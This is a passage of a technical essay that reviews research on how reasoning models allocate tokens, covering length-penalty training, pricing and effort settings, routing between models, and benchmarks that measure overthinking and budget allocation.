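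Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, do train a model to give up. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model from 2024, three math problems in one prompt, to answer in order with a total of 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, the model predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or it decides to skip the problem. In the first stage of training, it learns from examples, including examples of skipping problems that it failed in every sampled attempt. The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the reward

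R = Σᵢ 1{answer i is right and the predicted cost level was right}

This formula has no per-token penalty. The cap creates the tradeoff, since tokens used on the first problem are no longer available for the third.

When the hardest problems came first and the limit was only 512 tokens, training raised the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model from 2025, scored 0.49 under the same limit. The small model had spent most of its tokens on the early problems before training, and it learned to save more for the later ones. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that doesn't predict how many tokens problems will take. It scored slightly higher at the familiar limit of 1,024 tokens (1.19 against 1.12) but much lower at 512 (0.68 against 0.93), so the predictions were useful mainly when tokens were scarcer than usual.

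Of the methods that train the model itself, this comes closest to (b), because the model has to weigh other uses for its tokens. But raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens barely improved the model's score, from about 37.7% to 38.0% of the available points when the problems were in mixed order. A model this small may have had little to gain from longer reasoning, or it may have kept the short reasoning it learned under the cap. The reward can also encourage padding, because a model that predicts 256 to 512 tokens but finishes in 200 gets no reward for a right answer unless it writes at least 56 more.

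These methods mostly select among ways of reasoning that the model can already produce. None is designed to find nearly the best program the hardware allows, which is what (c) claims agents will run. Reinforcement learning with a token penalty could in principle find better ways of reasoning as well as earlier stopping points, but Arora and Zanette's 100 training steps on 3,200 problems are a very small search through the programs that a machine could run.

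### How charging for tokens goes wrong

A penalty can push a model toward short answers faster than it can learn to reason briefly. Arora and Zanette saw this at α = 0.4, where length fell quickly and accuracy dropped more than at lower settings. It also happened when they divided each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does. If every attempt at a problem is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty. When they are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their standard deviation is α/√12, and the shortest answer's advantage is

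(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

This division cancels out the strength of the penalty, so a tiny α has as much effect as a large one. Accuracy fell sharply in training. Kassenaar and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both leave out the division. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another precaution, used in the Light-R1 project, of limiting the reward for shortening to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

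Models that choose between modes can also collapse into using only one. An early version of Kassenaar and colleagues' method offered only Short and Long, and they trained it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 steps. Right answers took only about 300 tokens, and longer reasoning didn't solve the problems the model got wrong, so training gave it no incentive to distinguish the modes. Even when the model nearly always chose Short, it wrote about 1,000 tokens, as many as in Long.

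Rewarding brevity can also lower accuracy on hard problems. Lee and colleagues tested a simple bonus of up to 0.2 for right answers, with the shortest getting the most and longer ones proportionally less. Compared with plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%, which they attribute to weaker self-correction. But accuracy rose by 3.3 points on another benchmark, so the average over four benchmarks barely changed. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that an excessive length penalty can reduce the reward for a long right answer almost to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from solving a problem that requires long reasoning.

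Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy in an idealized setting where the model can learn to answer every problem correctly with certainty. Thinking longer never improves the chance of being right in that setting, so the proof leaves out the tradeoff between computation and accuracy that makes it hard to decide when to stop.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from poor training methods. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest length penalties, cutting off reasoning at a fixed length. They changed other parts of the algorithm, including how it normalizes rewards and selects training problems, and shortened output by more than 70% while beating the accuracy of all earlier methods they compared. If they are right that inadequate optimization causes the loss, then a drop in accuracy after a length penalty doesn't show that the missing tokens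 were worth generating, because the same model might have learned to do without them.

### When the task or the price changes

Brevity seems to transfer well across tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li and Duo (2026) cut response length by 20–40% with similar or better accuracy. A model they trained only on math also wrote less when it programmed, followed instructions or answered general questions, with no loss of accuracy. Training a model to reason more briefly as an agent cut its token use on software tasks by 67%.

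These results suggest that compression also works outside the training tasks, but they don't show that judgment about which reasoning to cut transfers. A general habit of writing less would produce the same savings. That habit would lower accuracy on tasks where the removed reasoning mattered, and the loss might not show in average accuracy if such tasks were rare.

Precise length control transfers less well. L1-Exact's average length error rose from 3% on math to 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. Further training reduced the general reasoning error to 11%, so some of it came from too little training. The largest errors came when the prompt asked for long reasoning on questions that needed hardly any. A user who wants little waste might prefer the model to miss those targets.

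A penalty on computation set during training doesn't adjust when the price of computation changes. A developer can train a new version at a different α, which takes little compute for small models. Arora and Zanette's runs took about 20 hours each on at most eight GPUs. A company could therefore adjust successive versions to the price of computation, but each version would still treat a question worth ten cents the same as one worth a hundred dollars.

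### What developers disclose

Some companies have reported penalizing length in training. Arora and Zanette note that the technical report for Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2025, describes a length penalty in reinforcement learning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company NAVER, describes training with both of L1's rewards. The developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained for about 300 steps on exact lengths and then about 100 on maximums, "to greedily reduce the reasoning length when possible". This kind of training prepares a model for the effort settings that companies sell.

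In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* compared GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, with GPT-5 on requests from OpenAI employees. OpenAI ranked the requests by the number of tokens the model generated, including hidden reasoning. On the bottom 10% of requests, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the top 10%, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing code.

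A uniform penalty on tokens would tend to shorten responses at both ends of the ranking, so the training probably did more than penalize length. The result is what (b) would predict if the short requests needed little thought and the long ones benefited from more. But a ranking by tokens doesn't show which requests were difficult or valuable, and a model with a stronger habit of writing more when a task looks big would produce the same figures. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have to report how often each model succeeded on the longest requests, and whether GPT-5-Codex would have succeeded as often with half the time.

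## How prices and effort settings shape spending after training

A model's trained habits stay fixed after release, but people can still change how much it thinks. The developer sets prices and a default effort level, and users choose a model and an effort setting or leave the choice to a program. Whether these choices bring spending close to the best use of computation depends partly on whose costs developers and users respond to.

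### Whose costs count

In the worked example's $1 question, a thousand tokens cost the user 4 cents. We assume for illustration that they cost the provider 1 cent to generate. Under metered billing, the user does best at 3,670 tokens. The user and provider together would do best at about 6,440, because the other 3 cents are only a transfer from the user to the provider. The provider gains 3 cents per thousand tokens under metered billing but loses 1 cent under a subscription. An agent that is close to optimal for either the user or the provider could therefore be far from optimal for the other.

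Providers that bill by the token have a lot to gain from long reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on its benchmarks. But Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, from the time of Grok-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as the closed models that companies sold access to, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. Nous Research attributes the closed models' shorter reasoning to cost cutting. A company that releases its weights doesn't pay when someone else runs them, so it may have had less reason to economize.

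If buyers compare the cost of a finished task instead of the price of a token, companies whose models waste computation can lose customers to competitors under any billing plan. The testing firm Artificial Analysis plots models' scores against both cost and output tokens per task. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models occupy most of both frontiers, so few rivals match their scores for less money or with fewer tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 is the only model from another company on the token frontier.

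Competition on cost per task should reduce waste, and it rewards longer reasoning where that raises the score. But a benchmark awards the same points for a task however much a right answer would be worth to a customer, so thinking harder when the stakes are high doesn't improve a model's ranking. This competition therefore supports claim (a), that agents will waste less, better than it supports claim (b), that spending will track the marginal value of thought.

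### Lower prices and shorter reasoning

Prices for top models fell in November 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI made the same cut with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026).

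New competitors have forced much larger price cuts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, and credits the arrival of DeepSeek-R1. Bills may not shrink as tokens get cheaper, because people also buy more of them. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, doesn't give the period of that growth.

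The new output price is 4 cents per thousand tokens, the same as in the worked example. At the old price of 5 cents, the best stopping point on the $1 question was about 3,220 tokens, so the price cut alone should lead a well-adjusted agent to use about 14% more tokens.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens". 雷峰网's *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's test of professional work, with 22% fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on another test, Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. The price cut can't explain all of that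 saving. The largest discount, 60%, was on cached input, which is text the software has already processed. Even a bill made up entirely of cached input would have fallen only to 40% of its previous size. The new model must also have used fewer tokens or drawn more of its input from the cache.

These figures are compatible with (b), because a model that gets more from each token should often use fewer tokens, even at a lower price. They would count against (b) if OpenAI had removed reasoning that was still worth its cost. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, a personal blog post (micjm, 2026), suggests that it did. The post compares models with their opponents on the same coding-agent tasks and finds that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reason much less, relative to those opponents, than their predecessors did. Chance would rarely produce drops this large (p = 0.0064 for Astra and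 0.00013 for Sol). Reasoning less than opponents is underthinking only if more reasoning would have been worth its cost, so this comparison alone does not show that the two models are "underthinking outliers", as the post calls them.

GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on Artificial Analysis' general index but none on its index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3 points on the coding index, mainly because it left key facts out of its responses more often. This happened at maximum effort, the setting at which users request the most thinking the model offers. The omissions could come from too little thinking, or from writing shorter answers after the same amount of reasoning.

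Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained both that the models declared tasks finished too soon and that they got stuck in unproductive loops. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If the testers were right, the models think too little on some tasks and too much on others, and shortening their thinking on every task would fix the second problem but worsen the first.

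### Effort settings

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows what each effort setting bought on the firm's general index. OpenAI released this model in September 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, which gives the last column:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Output cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | – |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | $44 |
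| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | $123 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | no gain |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | $550 |

A user who picks an effort level is making a rough value-of-computation decision, by judging whether the next level up is worth its price. The hard part is knowing which level a task needs. Five levels are enough to choose fairly well, because each uses 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens as the one below, and on the $1 question any amount from 2,500 to 5,000 tokens came within two cents of the best result.

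Prompts and models differ in ways the averages don't show. Simon Willison, a programmer, asks every new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. In his *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens at low effort and 12,638 at maximum. These counts include the drawing code, so the hidden reasoning probably grew by an even larger factor. GPT-5.6 Terra's token count barely changed over part of the effort range, from 2,312 at low to 2,486 at high.

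Willison repeated the test with GPT-6.2 Astra. Judging from the costs he gives, the model used about 2,890 tokens at high effort, down from 3,671 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 22,180 at maximum effort, up from 12,638. This is weak evidence because there was only one drawing per setting, but it suggests that OpenAI may have widened the range of the effort control instead of shortening reasoning at every setting.

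The highest effort setting can also lower performance. Franzen cites Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, where maximum effort cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than the cheaper xhigh setting. On average, the extra effort on those tasks would not have been worthwhile even if tokens had been free.

Users who don't set an effort level get the developer's default, which differs between models. *The Price of Thinking* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, it also tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition problems, with five attempts per problem both with effort set to high and with no setting. The documented default was high, so the two should have cost the same. Calls with the explicit setting cost 15% more on average (8.0 cents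 against 7.0), with no detectable difference in accuracy. The explicit call always came first, so the order might have contributed. If the setting caused the difference, even a buyer who reads the documentation can't be sure how much thinking a named level provides.

### Routing between models

Choosing a model is another way to buy more or less computation. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at 2.3 cents per attempt, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Each additional right answer from Fable cost about $2.89, so Fable was the better choice only when a right answer was worth more than that. A difference of two problems is too small for a reliable estimate, but a buyer with enough data could do the same calculation for any pair of models.

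A router is a program that makes this choice for each request. One common design, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou described in 2023 as FrugalGPT, tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one only if the answer seems inadequate. This can save a lot of money. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), the strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, costs 40 times as much per token as the cheap one, Claude Haiku 5.5. If both models use the same number of tokens, trying Haiku first adds 2.5% to the cost of an Opus call, so it saves money if more than 2.5% of Haiku's answers are good enough and the router can recognize them at no cost. If Haiku needs ten times as many tokens, the break-even point rises to 25%.

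That study fixed the effort at medium for every call except the router's own, so the router could choose which model to use but not its effort level. Anthropic also offers the reverse arrangement, which Franzen describes, where a cheaper model does the work and consults Fable when it gets stuck. In that arrangement, the cheaper model decides when to use more computation.

With good routing, a system could come close to the best use of computation even if every model inside it followed a fixed pattern of spending. To satisfy (b), the system has to combine information that is usually held in different places. Users know what a right answer is worth to them but rarely know how much another thousand tokens would help. A router can estimate the typical benefit of more computation from past requests, but it can't take the stakes into account unless someone states them.

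### When the cheaper model costs more

Buyers who choose by list price can end up paying more. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run, up to 28 times as much. A revised version of the paper adds agent tasks, for a total of twelve sets, and finds reversals in 32% of comparisons.

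Longer reasoning explains most reversals on single-response tasks, according to the summary in *The Price of Thinking*. On agent tasks, additional steps and longer histories also contribute. According to the same summary, Chen and colleagues analyzed cost separately from quality and ran each model at only one reasoning setting. A reversal therefore doesn't prove waste, because the model that cost more may have been right more often.

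Anthropic's results on FrontierCode 2.0 come closer to showing waste, because Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored nearly the same. Opus cost $12.82 per task at maximum effort, while Fable cost $6.72 at high effort, even though Opus has half the list price. Part of the difference comes from the effort settings, so Opus might have scored almost as well at a cheaper setting.

### Computation that token counts miss

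Reasoning can also get shorter because a model uses more computation for each token. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as its leading model, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the new model used a third as many tokens per coding task at maximum effort. It still cost about 15% more per task because the price per token was 2.5 times as high. A larger model would explain both changes, since it uses more computation for each token and may need fewer of them. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size, and the higher price could reflect a bigger profit margin.

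As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 300 billion parameters and writes 3,000 tokens therefore does about as much computation as one that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 9,000 tokens. Comparing only their token counts would make it seem that the larger model did a third as much computation.

Models may also be doing more unwritten reasoning per token. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As that ability grows, a model could write less while solving equally hard problems, even if it gets no better at judging when to stop.

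Designs such as the looped transformer could widen the gap by moving more of a model's reasoning out of words and into its internal numerical states. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this line of research. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that the company Thinking Machines had released a looped transformer with open weights, Inkling 2 Mini, but it scores only 20 on an index where the leading models score about 60.

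Cost per task reflects some of this hidden computation, since providers tend to charge more for tokens from larger models, but it also includes their profit margins. Token counts are most reliable for comparing one model's behavior across problems or settings, because computation per token then stays roughly the same.

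## When models stop and which problems they work on

To judge whether a model uses tokens sensibly, experimenters need to know what the tokens accomplished as well as how many the model used. On a single problem, they can interrupt the reasoning at different points and check the answer. When several problems share one token budget, experimenters can see which ones the model works on.

### Cutting finished reasoning short

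Besides proving a theorem on outcome rewards, Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a model's reasoning it could have left out. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, all from 2025. Each model attempted 60 grade-school problems and 150 competition problems three times, and 1,880 of the 2,520 attempts reached the right answer. The researchers divided each correct attempt into steps of about a paragraph, cut it off after each step in turn, and made the model answer immediately. They counted every step after the earliest cutoff that gave the right answer as redundant.

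By this measure, 61% to 93% of steps were redundant, depending on the model and the problem set. On the hardest competition problems, the range was 46% to 85%. On a question about the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 took 86 steps, but the first was enough to reach the right answer. It used the other 85 to rederive the result in different ways and to consider what base the logarithm had. On a base-conversion problem, it needed all 45 of its steps.

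In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough in at least half of the correct attempts. Many first steps do little more than restate the problem, so these models can probably solve many of the problems without writing anything down. When GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, answered from the same partial reasoning, redundancy was only 31% to 60%.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more careful version of this method in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They ran six open models from 2025 on 963 questions, with 16 attempts per question, and collected 16 answers at every cutoff so they could measure accuracy there rather than record a single hit or miss. They also kept the failed attempts. On average, 64.3% of reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage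 points below the peak.

The table gives their results for each question set, averaged over the six models. The last column shows how much a right answer must be worth for full reasoning to be better than none, calculated from their figures at 4 cents per thousand tokens.

| Question set | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost after the peak | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Average tokens | Break-even value |
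|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79% | 2 points | 69% | 95% | 3,678 | $0.58 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57% | 5 points | 13% | 67% | 13,121 | $0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61% | 17 points | 37% | 63% | 5,668 | $0.87 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60% | 12 points | 26% | 62% | 10,659 | $1.17 |

Of the problem sets, MATH500 had the most redundant reasoning but lost the least accuracy from it. Reasoning as a whole still raised accuracy on MATH500 by about 26 points. An agent that had to choose between full reasoning and none should therefore reason in full on any MATH500 question worth more than 58 cents, even though nearly four fifths of the tokens come after accuracy peaks.

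### Reasoning past a right answer, or stopping before one

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measured answer drift, which it calls harmful overthinking, by counting attempts that would have been right if stopped earlier but ended with a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 got 58.3% of problems right and drifted from a right answer to a wrong one on another 33.3%. Stopping every attempt at its first right answer would therefore have raised accuracy to 91.7%, and on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%.

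Most of their experiments used models that reason about images. For these models, the gain from ideal stopping averaged nearly 10 points. The later mistakes usually came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and much less often from arithmetic errors. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation was that herring would increase.

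Models can also stop too soon. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions in 72 subjects and separately on hard reasoning tasks. No model thought optimally. Reasoning models often used hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without doing any better, while models that don't reason before answering thought too little on the hard tasks. Those failures on hard tasks are weak evidence about judgment, because a model without a reasoning mode can't choose how long to reason. A reasoning model that gives up on a problem it could have solved is better evidence of underthinking, and this happened in some of the experiments with shared budgets.

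### Why hindsight overstates waste

Suppose an agent's answer is 90% likely to be right, and a check that costs 8 cents would correct 80% of wrong answers and leave right answers alone. The check raises the chance of a right answer by 8 percentage points. If a right answer is worth $2, that increase is worth 16 cents, twice the cost of the check, even though the check changes nothing 92% of the time.

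The check uses 2,000 tokens, which cost 8 cents at 4 cents per thousand. Suppose the solution also took 2,000 tokens. Out of 100 attempts, 98 end in a right answer. In 90 of those, an experimenter who cut the reasoning short would find that half the tokens were redundant. In the other 8, none were. Average redundancy would be 46%, even though every check was worth its cost, judged in advance. If a right answer were worth only 50 cents, each check would gain an average of 4 cents and cost 8. The checks would then be wasteful, but measured redundancy would still be 46%. The percentages that Zhai and colleagues report therefore can't show how much of the reasoning was a mistake.

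Picking the best cutoff after seeing all the answers exaggerates waste further, because a model can hit the right answer by luck. A GPQA question has four options, so ten independent guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Qwen3's attempts at these questions averaged about 125 steps, and each step gave it another chance to be right. Answers from neighboring cutoffs are far from independent, so luck probably plays a smaller part than this suggests. Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck because harmful cases were less common in their multiple-choice image questions (11%) than in their open-answer ones (24%). That comparison would be more convincing if the two kinds of question were equally hard and took equally long.

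Guan and colleagues measured how much chance affects their result. When they used only 4 of the 16 answers at each cutoff, the share of tokens after the peak rose from 64% to 75%, because a few lucky answers can make an early cutoff look like the best one. With more than 16 answers, the share might fall below 64%. Their method also counts all the reasoning as excess when a model is wrong at every cutoff. Those tokens were useless, but a model can't always predict that it will fail.

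### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would estimate the value of further reasoning using only what the agent could have known at the time. The experimenter would choose the cutoffs before seeing any results. At each cutoff, some copies of the model would answer immediately and others would first reason for, say, another thousand tokens. The experimenter would then average the difference in accuracy over attempts that looked alike at the cutoff, such as those in which the model was equally confident, including attempts that eventually failed. The value of the extra reasoning is this average difference multiplied by the stakes, minus the price of the extra tokens.

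To test for underthinking, an experimenter could keep the model reasoning past the point where it would otherwise stop and see whether accuracy improves enough to justify the extra tokens. The test should use extensions of several lengths, because a short one may show no gain where a long one would.

A stopping rule that works without the answer key also gives fair evidence. If the tokens it saves are worth more than the accuracy it loses on new problems, the model was wasting at least the difference. The simple rules in these studies don't do very well. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row ended on the same number. This cut its reasoning from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate number before the final calculation. At four tokens for every three words, the rule saves about 5 cents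 per problem, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than about 12 cents.

Caldarella and colleagues stopped their models once the answer stayed the same for two steps in a row. Reasoning fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. If a right answer is worth $1, the rule has to save 3.3 cents per problem to break even, which is 825 tokens at the same token price. The omitted steps must therefore average about 70 tokens each, before counting the cost of asking for an answer after every step. Harmful cases rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Stopping early can leave a model with a wrong answer that it would have corrected later.

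Guan and colleagues calculated the best possible results for three kinds of stopping decision, using the measured accuracies that a real agent wouldn't have:

| What the ideal rule can choose | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71% | 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35% | 76% |
| A separate stopping point for each attempt | 14% | 81% |

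Full reasoning scored 72.3%, measured the same way. The figures for separate stopping points depend most on luck, because they come from picking the best of many cutoffs in each attempt. The figures for a single limit per question are more reliable, because each limit has to suit 16 attempts at once. But an agent would need to know the question's whole accuracy curve to set that limit, including whether it will ever find the answer. One published method of each kind fell short of the corresponding ideal, but the gap reflects both poor judgment and the lack of information that no method could have had.

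### Exams with one budget

Point values in a prompt avoid part of the hindsight problem, since the model has them before it starts. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions with one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The model received all the questions and their point values at once and was asked to maximize its total score. It could work in any order, skip questions and return to them later. Once it had finished reasoning or run out of tokens, it gave its answers in a separate step that didn't count toward the limit.

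The experimenters tested seven models: two distilled DeepSeek models and three Qwen3 models from 2025, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro from 2026. There were 50 exams of each length. The same questions appeared in random order, easiest first, or hardest first. Scoring also varied: questions were worth 10 points each, a random 1 to 15 points, more if they were harder, or more if they were easier. To measure effort, the experimenters counted the tokens between mentions of one question's label and the next.

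The table shows averages over the seven models. The correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving order and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Effort and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
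| Score compared with an even split of tokens | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into later ones, especially in long exams. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect weakened as the budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that the models used more tokens on hard questions because they kept going once they had started one, not because they planned to.

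Effort hardly depended on how many points a question was worth. If every question had the accuracy curve of the worked example, ideal effort would rise steadily with point value, and the correlation between them would be close to 1. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the ideal correlation would be lower, and Fan and colleagues don't calculate it. But they assigned points at random, independently of difficulty and position, so an agent that used the point values well should still have shown a clearly positive correlation. For these seven models, the weak correlation is direct evidence against claim (b), that spending tracks the marginal value of thought. However, the experiment caps tokens instead of charging for them, so using them carries no penalty until they run out.

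When tokens are scarce, the best plan may be to finish a few questions and ignore the rest. In 20-question exams, the five older models did substantial work on 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. Whether they picked the right questions matters more than how many they worked on. To check this, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and divided the question's points by the tokens used. Questions the model got wrong counted as having no value. They then compared the questions each model had worked on in the exam with the same number of questions offering the most points per token.

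In 10-question exams with random points, the two sets overlapped by 0.59 on average, the same as a random choice would give. The overlap with the first questions on the page was 0.76. About 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had failed to solve on its own. This comparison relies on hindsight, because the models couldn't see in advance how much computation each question would take or whether they would solve it. But they could see the points, and choosing by points alone should have beaten chance.

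### Changing the instructions and the order

The original prompt may have encouraged the models to work straight through. It describes the questions as ones "that you need to answer" and ends with an instruction to "think through each question carefully". Fan and colleagues therefore tried adding advice. Telling the five older models that questions differ in difficulty and that they should plan their spending raised the share of questions that got substantial work in 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. Permission to skip questions raised it to 45%. A suggestion to recheck answers had little effect or made things slightly worse.

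Planning advice spread the tokens more evenly but didn't shift them toward questions worth more points. In the older models, the correlation between effort and points in 20-question exams fell from 0.16 to 0.08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro followed the order of the page even more closely than it had without the advice. These models apparently divided the budget without working out how the points should affect the division.

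The order of the questions mattered most when easy questions carried the most points. A model could then do well by working from the top if the easiest questions came first. When the hardest came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points. They were the strongest models in the study, so being good at math didn't prevent the drop.

Most of the older models lost little in the same test, and some of them did respond to the points. In exams with the hardest questions first, Qwen3-32B's solving order had a correlation of 0.26 with position when all questions were worth the same. When only the points were changed, so that easy questions were worth more, the correlation fell to −0.25, meaning the model tended to start near the bottom of the page. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the same change lowered the correlation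 from 0.90 to 0.34. These models may have some sensitivity to value that didn't show up in the exams with random points, since points that rise steadily down the page may be easier to notice.

The even split gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. In 20-question exams, it beat every model's own allocation, by an average of 5 points. Separate prompts also prevent questions from interfering with each other, so bad allocation may not explain the whole difference. In 5-question exams, four of the seven models did better with their own allocation.

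Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on predicting the output of short programs. Models solved the problems almost exactly in page order (0.99), and their effort was nearly unrelated to points (0.02). The experiment didn't include any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also tested models as their developers released them, and further training can change this behavior. In ROI-Reasoning, a much smaller model trained under a shared token cap learned to save tokens for later problems.

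### Plans made before the work starts

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model saw a set of about 30 problems and, before starting, had to list the ones it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. In the main test, the total budget was half the tokens the model had used when it solved the whole set without this limit.

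The experimenters scored each plan using the model's earlier answers and token counts, without having the model solve the problems again. A score of 0 matches the average result of a random order, and 1 matches the best possible plan. When the scoring counted the tokens each planned problem had used earlier, instead of the tokens the plan assigned to it, the average score was 0.10. The models were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing and ordering problems.

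The average fell to −0.60 when the token assignments were binding. Under this rule, a problem earned nothing if its assignment was even one token below the recorded token count, but the whole assignment still came out of the budget. The random orders used for comparison didn't have to meet this requirement, so a negative score doesn't mean that a random plan would have scored higher under the same rule. The scoring also counts a model given fewer tokens as failing, though it might write a shorter solution.

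Even so, the models divided the budget poorly among the problems they chose. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's choice and order of problems but split the budget equally among them, they recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. Giving each problem the computation it was recorded as using, plus 20%, recovered 89%. An even split would have improved on the models' own allocations, much as it did in the long exams.

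They also mixed in questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. In ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, turning it on raised the share of these questions that the models left out of their plans from 26% to 47%. When every question in the set was unanswerable, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B still assigned tokens to nearly all of them. This failure counts against (b) as well as (a).

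### Tests of newer models

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in August 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from that spring. Each contest had six problems in math, programming or abstract reasoning. The six problems shared one limit, set at 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. In one version, the model reasoned without tools and the limit applied to tokens. In the other, it could run programs and the limit applied to the number of actions, so reasoning between actions didn't count toward it.

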